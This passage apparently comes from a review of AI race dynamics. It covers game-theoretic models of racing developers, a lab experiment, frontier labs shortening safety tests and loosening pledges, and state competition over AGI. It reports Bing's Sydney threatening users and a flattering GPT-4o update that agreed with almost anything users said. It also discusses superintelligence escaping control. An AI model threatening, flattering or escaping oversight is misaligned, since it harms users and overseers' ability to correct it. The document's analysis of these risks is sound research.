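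Risk generally rises with decisiveness (*m*), because cutting corners then does more to improve a competitor's chance of winning. The effect of knowing rivals' capabilities also depends on decisiveness. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, those who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close drop their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main comparison, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because close rivals gain too little from cutting corners.

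It isn't obvious which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers know what their effort will achieve. Language models have improved fairly steadily with more compute, which suggests a high *m*. A race to build a quite different kind of AI might depend much more on luck.

There are historical examples on both sides. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. He reversed that decision after the Soviets launched Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Sputnik was a visible capability in the relevant sense because it surprised a rival that turned out to be close behind.

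But secrecy encouraged a race over long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 of them to the Soviet Union's four. Hiding capabilities reassures rivals only if they don't overestimate what is hidden. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

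They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. When enmity is at its maximum, both states are equally responsible for the outcome, and neither knows its capability, safety can fall by half. This version seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place may also have a dangerous system.

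The effect of a large gap between rivals can also depend on how hostile they are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind usually doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in that model lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A long lead between bitter enemies is therefore less reassuring than *Racing to the precipice* suggests.

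### Companies that can respond to each other

In all the versions of *Racing to the precipice* described so far, teams choose their level of safety once, but real companies can watch what happens and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of all its past progress.

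Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than racing speed. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below it. Above it, both companies face a hazard, *λ*, the rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard stays the same or grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. The companies can avoid it by pacing, or advancing together at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

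Each company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when both advance. They also discount future profits at rate *r*, so later profits count for less.

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If time were measured in years, a constant hazard of 0.5 would mean a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and a constant hazard of 1 would mean a 63% chance.

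| Hazard in the example | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Growing faster is worth more to the companies than avoiding the danger, even if both could agree to slow down |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Pacing pays if the rival responds in kind, and racing pays if the rival always races |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | The danger is so great that a company gains by slowing down even while its rival races |

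When the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. Even in the top range, companies that start too far above the threshold keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

In the middle range, the companies face a coordination problem. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each company's payoff relative to its starting profit is 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so pacing together would leave both about 16% better off. But a company with a small lead that slows down alone gets only 0.340, so each can be right to race as long as it expects the other to.

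In this model, a commercial hit could push companies towards racing by convincing them that profits rise faster with capability than they had thought. If their estimate of *α* rose from 2 to 2.5, the cutoffs would move to 0.75 and 1.25. At a constant hazard of 0.6, the two companies could have paced before the hit but could only race after it. A frightening incident could push them towards pacing by raising their estimate of the hazard. Faster safety research also favours pacing because it lowers the cutoffs, which fall to 0.25 and 0.5 with *g* at 0.75 and *α* back at 2.

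The hazards in the example are very high because a disaster costs these companies only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

#### What happens when capabilities are hidden

So far the model has assumed that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag, *L*, between developing a capability internally and deploying it, when the rival first sees it. A company that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing too, but the lead remains, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

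Companies can sustain pacing with any lag above the upper cutoff, but below the lower cutoff they can't sustain it however short the lag is. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag doesn't exceed a maximum. For the example above with a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of 0.61 units of time, or about seven months if the unit is a year. At a hazard of 0.6, it gives only about one month. Companies that are only just willing to pace therefore need to see each other's work almost at once. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to report on models before release, and name METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models.

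More transparency doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two companies that can stop developing but can't start again. Only further development risks disaster. If each company immediately sees the other stop, the race ends by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, both can end up racing forever because each expects the other to.

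*Racing to Ruin* then adds a chance that the rival is reckless and will never stop. When the companies trust each other very little, they always race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make the outcome worse, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

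### Why the models disagree about secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing rivals' capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* concludes that hiding capabilities makes it more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the models differ in what the players know about and how they can use that knowledge.

In *Racing to the precipice*, each team starts with a fixed capability and can learn only how close its rivals are. Everyone chooses once, so a team can't reward a rival for being careful or punish one for cutting corners. The team with the highest score is certain to win, so discovering a close rival leaves the leader little choice but to take risks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the companies already know that they start level, so neither can be surprised by how close its rival is. Each learns whether the other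 is still going slowly and can speed up if it isn't. The threat of that response makes pacing possible.

A public launch shows rivals roughly how good a company's released model is, and so how close they are to it, which is the kind of knowledge that Armstrong and colleagues worried about. It reveals much less about what the company is currently training, which rivals would need to know before they could trust it to hold back. Product launches could therefore make a race worse even if full transparency would make it better. A company that regularly deployed everything it developed would give rivals both kinds of knowledge, but it would also provide the demonstrations that attract new competitors.

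### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These models are usefully simple, but they can't show how much coordination would slow AI developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race between three laboratories. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research, and the laboratories compete on how much they put into capability research.

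If the laboratories race, they get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common pace chosen only to maximise their combined value, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had supplied them as judgements. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, that compute doubles every six months, and that a year of safety research removes a large part of the remaining danger. Gan's results, which are the 69 months, the 6% and the explanation of the gap, all depend on these assumptions.

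#### The part played by the contest

A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger enough to make up for what the laboratory loses by waiting. Under a common rule, the required reduction is simply *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For a laboratory in a race it is

***N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π***

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much arriving a month earlier improves the odds of becoming the commercial leader, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the leader as a prize. The discount rate counts *N* times because each laboratory considers only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. The rest of the formula is the contest for leadership. With three laboratories, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the total is 8.3% a month, and the contest accounts for 7.5 points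 of it.

Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, but it can't prove that the contest causes racing. The required strength is not extreme, since a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

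If the contest were removed but each laboratory still ignored the others' losses, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. But the two causes of racing reinforce each other, so the contest's share of the improvement depends on which cause is removed first. If the laboratories first took full account of the danger they created, removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. With an assumed 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the contest is no longer clearly the larger cause.

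#### More laboratories

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

A third laboratory adds 22 percentage points of risk, and a fourth adds only six more. This fits the idea that an early entrant does more harm than a late one, although the fourth adds so little partly because the other laboratories run out of compute to move into research. Gan also tries a version in which every extra laboratory adds its own danger. Each laboratory may then race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

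The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it less than a thousandth of compute. The takeoff still finishes in under six years because total compute keeps growing. A rule that also weighed the public's interests might make the takeoff slower or faster, because Gan counts neither the benefits to customers nor the harm to anyone outside the industry.

If only one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when every laboratory follows the rule. Voluntary safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, don't limit laboratories' speed, so in this model they don't slow the race.

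#### Publishing everything

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace by themselves if each published all its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's models equally, so each would have to weigh the whole danger against its own gain from finishing sooner.

This result is surprising next to *Racing to the precipice*, where teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions at all. The results differ because those teams can still get ahead by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's model safety effort is fixed and an advance gives no advantage, since rivals receive it immediately. Bostrom's fear that openness would bunch competitors together applies to intermediate cases, where laboratories share enough to stay close but can still win.

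Real publication would fall into that range. Laboratories would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would benefit too. A company that releases an impressive chatbot without explaining how it works has published almost nothing in Gan's sense.

Other inputs change the size of these results more than their direction. If the racing takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would lengthen the takeoff to 84 months. If the racing takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make laboratories choose to spend half their compute on capability research, so the calibration would fail.

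### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

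The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner risked a setback, and it harmed no one else, so the game left out the shared danger of an AI race. Everyone also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

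Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

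When the researchers explored the data for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times higher, depending on the statistical model, if the rival had just chosen it. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because in a model that gave each pair its own starting level, the factor was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players could see everything their rivals did, and they also tended to answer a safe move with a safe one, much as in the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

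The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.11). The pattern disappeared or reversed after a player's own Unsafe move. The experiment gives fair support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but only slight evidence that falling behind causes it.

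In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in races of two to five competitors. They found no common pattern across seven models, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, and rewording the game could change how models played.

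## Whether competition has made developers less careful

Most formal models of an AI race predict that developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Since late 2022, frontier developers have shortened safety tests, published safety reports late and withdrawn promises, and all of them have had close rivals. This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because these years include no period without close rivals for comparison, and other things were changing too, such as how often developers release models and how much testing they can automate. The most useful evidence is therefore the reasons people inside the companies gave for these decisions.

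### Launches timed against a rival

Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot the day after Google announced Bard. In long conversations the chatbot, Sydney, threatened some of its first users and urged Roose, the New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said that long conversations confused the model and that laboratory tests could not have revealed the problem. But a user had complained that Sydney was rude in November 2022, when Microsoft was testing an earlier version in India, so the company had some warning.

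Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". The following month, according to The New York Times, another Microsoft executive told colleagues in an email that it would be a fatal error to worry just then about things they could fix later. These statements are good evidence that competition put Microsoft in a hurry, but weaker evidence that it shortened Sydney's testing. The email came after the launch, and nobody outside the company knows how much longer Microsoft would otherwise have tested.

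OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. If its sources were right, OpenAI shortened a safety test to get ahead of a rival, although it completed the test and judged the model safe enough to release.

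### Shorter tests and late reports

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week with newer models.

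A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which can be read as a reply. In it, the company explains that it can now improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follows if an internal safety group asks for it.

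Reducing testing is reasonable up to a point, because a modest update to a familiar model needs less testing than GPT-4 did. But some dangers take time to assess. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe, and they can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

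City AM mentions that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. That describes the market but doesn't show that any rival's release led OpenAI to shorten a particular test.

The same is true of an update to GPT-4o that month. An OpenAI employee boasted on X that the company had never shipped one so quickly, and within days OpenAI withdrew it because the model agreed with almost anything users told it. OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had thought the model was slightly off. Speed may have contributed to the mistake, but no public evidence connects it to a competitor.

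Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published no safety report on it for about three weeks. The first report contained little detail. Google had promised in 2023 to publish such reports for its major new models, but it said that this release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. The only evidence that competition caused the delay is its timing, since Google was releasing models quickly in a crowded market. A late report doesn't mean that a company skipped tests, but it leaves outsiders unable to check while people are already using the model.

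### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that such a release would make severe harm more likely whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less of it. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the release had happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

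Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The conditions rule out matching a reckless competitor, but the least careful developer would still set the level that OpenAI has to beat. However, the clause only gives permission, so it shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, not that OpenAI had weakened any. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI must test for, but for a reason unrelated to rivals. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

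Anthropic had a similar clause first, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its clause six months later. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, which would mean that companies imitate each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards, but the only evidence of copying is the order of events.

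In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Some demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

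In this case Anthropic itself names competition as a cause. It argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes Kaplan telling Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Much the same reasoning keeps the two companies racing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

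Anthropic also gave other reasons for the change: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connects the change to a Pentagon pressure campaign at the time.

The old rules may also have been about to require more work from Anthropic. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) stated on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had already begun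 publishing reports on those risks voluntarily, so the timing doesn't prove that it was avoiding the work.

Williams and Freund had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they consider the practical loss smaller than it looks. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

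### The race to the top

Anthropic had hoped that competition would make developers more careful. In what it calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a safeguard, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, and the safeguard eventually becomes an industry standard or a law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei claimed that other companies "all followed suit" within months of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

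The claim requires evidence that a company adopted a safeguard because a competitor had it, and that the company gave something up to do so. It is easy to show that companies copied each other's documents. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track.

But competitors were not the only influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the general approach to METR, which is not a competitor. Governments also pushed for safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and Google DeepMind had released its first only days before. Copying will be even harder to interpret from now on, because developers must also comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) presented its newest framework as an explanation of how its practices fit California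 and European Union rules.

Filters that block help with biological weapons are better evidence, since they use compute and sometimes block legitimate researchers. Anthropic introduced strong filters in May 2025 and reports that some other companies now have similar ones. It has also promised to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. The hardest test is whether a company keeps an expensive commitment when its rivals make none. Anthropic has kept its filters but gave up its commitment to pause, which could have cost it far more than the filters do.

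Some developers have expanded their safety teams. Google DeepMind said its team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. This shows that safety research can still add staff despite competition, but it doesn't show that safety kept its share of a growing company. In May 2024, however, OpenAI broke up the team responsible for controlling future, much more capable systems. Leike, who had led the team, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. His move gives some support to Amodei's claim that safer companies attract recruits.

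Rival companies have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each checked the other's models for misaligned behaviour and published the results, including unflattering ones. A company that cared only about winning would probably not have agreed to this. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a launch.

#### Whether buyers reward safety

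Companies may also take care because customers want reliable products. A bank doesn't want a chatbot that insults its clients, and Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to restrain Sydney. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely and still rarely cut corners on safety. Regulators have to approve their products, lawsuits make mistakes expensive, and doctors and patients strongly prefer drugs with a proven record. Grey and Segerie think AI companies face much weaker pressure of this kind, partly because customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe.

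Customers may prefer the worse model. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o before its release liked it. Buyers also care mostly about faults that affect them. A law firm will pay for a model that doesn't invent court cases, but it gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from using the model to make a weapon. Commercial pressure should therefore improve reliability much more than it reduces catastrophic risk.

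### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

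Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, and 68 of them rated "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than harm to a tenth of humanity. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

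| Risk | Average severity, carrying on as before | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as before | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, but the ranking is uncertain because the 95% interval for its 16.6% estimate (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with the intervals for the other three. The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ratings are also opinions about the next five years, so they can't show whether competition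 has already made developers careless.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that pragmatic efforts cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for the other risks in the table. One participant argued that developers could calm the race fairly easily by creating a jointly owned insurer, which would set minimum standards and let them police one another. Another expected companies to release models they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies have done with their products. Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the pragmatic efforts would be, so some experts may have imagined much stronger measures than others.

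## How visible capabilities draw in governments

A government can slow a race between companies by applying the same rules to all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that this is much harder when the competitors are states. An impressive product could help start a race between the United States and China if officials in one country take it as a sign that the other is pulling ahead.

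### How a product becomes a security question

Officials can't assess a rival's AI from satellite photographs the way they can count its missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. A product that everyone can try may therefore shape officials' view of a rival's strength more than it should.

Officials also need a reason to think AI matters for power, and politicians and companies have given them one. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2026 Donald Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials who believe this treat research budgets as defence spending and export controls as defence policy.

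The companies that build AI stand to gain from this belief. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that some rules, including ones on copyright, would hurt America in a race with China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Those cases are a good reason to check the companies' claims, though some of the claims may be true.

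#### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that began in China. According to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 a stronger version beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and the authorities barred Chinese websites from showing the match live. Two months later China published a national plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

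Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo had made a deep impression on politicians. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering was working on a national AI strategy before the match, and the AI plans that the Obama administration published in October 2016 gave Beijing another reason to act. AlphaGo probably made China's strategy more ambitious and brought it forward somewhat. This is still a good example of an indirect effect, because a Go program itself poses almost no danger.

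A government can declare AI a priority without knowing which kind will matter, and the plan did little to start a race in language models. Most managers at big Chinese companies didn't commit large budgets to them until ChatGPT came out five years later.

#### ChatGPT and the chip controls

American officials evidently saw AI as a source of power before ChatGPT came out. On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before its release, the United States barred companies without a licence from selling China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools for making such chips. Officials were worried about weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

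ChatGPT may have influenced the US export controls that followed. In October 2023 the government tightened its rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. It might have closed that gap anyway, but the AI boom had made the chips far more valuable. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would also have restricted exports of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

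#### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could download it, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in maths and coding about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

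A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors wrongly feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Big technology companies increased their capital spending that year, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

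DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost a month before the crash, and specialists had discussed both. As with ChatGPT, the reaction came when ordinary people started using the product. Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

It is harder to find a policy that R1 clearly caused. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, at the White House on 21 January, before most politicians had heard of R1. In April the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip made for that market, but it reversed the decision in July. It later allowed sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Supporters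 of the export controls could say that DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips, while opponents could cite R1 as evidence that the controls had failed.

R1 may have had more effect in China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, met the premier on the day of the release, and in February he attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping. The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. If so, DeepSeek's success had made the state want to protect a private laboratory.

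### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and then quickly produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He expected the US government to take charge of the work before the end of the decade and wanted America and its allies to finish well ahead of China.

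In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It wanted Congress to give leading AI and cloud companies long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority. Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote a month later in *The Manhattan Trap* that this view had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general lead in technology over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

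The closest the US government has come to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the two have little else in common. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. Private companies continue to build the frontier models. An executive order can't provide new money, which has to come from Congress.

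A real crash programme might not need much money either. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion today. Together, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend that much on capital expenditure every two or three weeks in 2026. A government could add secrecy, protection from spies, faster permits for power stations and the authority to merge competing laboratories. A merger would end the race between American companies, which might make development safer, but China would then know that the United States was racing in earnest.

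### The case for racing, and the objections

*Against racing to AGI* counts a state as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its rivals. The case for racing depends on four premises: AGI gives decisive power, a rival is racing, a lead can be kept, and a lead improves safety.

#### AGI gives decisive power

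Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with AI of their own. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every submarine. Otherwise, the losing side could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

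Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to overwhelm another. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on making large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced slowly. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

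People who favour racing can reply that AI may soon improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. But such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that superintelligence could defeat any army, and argues that this makes racing a terrible idea. China and Russia would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. If the system escaped control, it could defeat its maker's army too. If it stayed under control, the few people who command it would have overwhelming power at home. Katzke and Futerman think this could make a coup far more likely and end the liberal democracy the project was supposed to protect.

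They see three ways to avoid a war, and none of them helps the case for racing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

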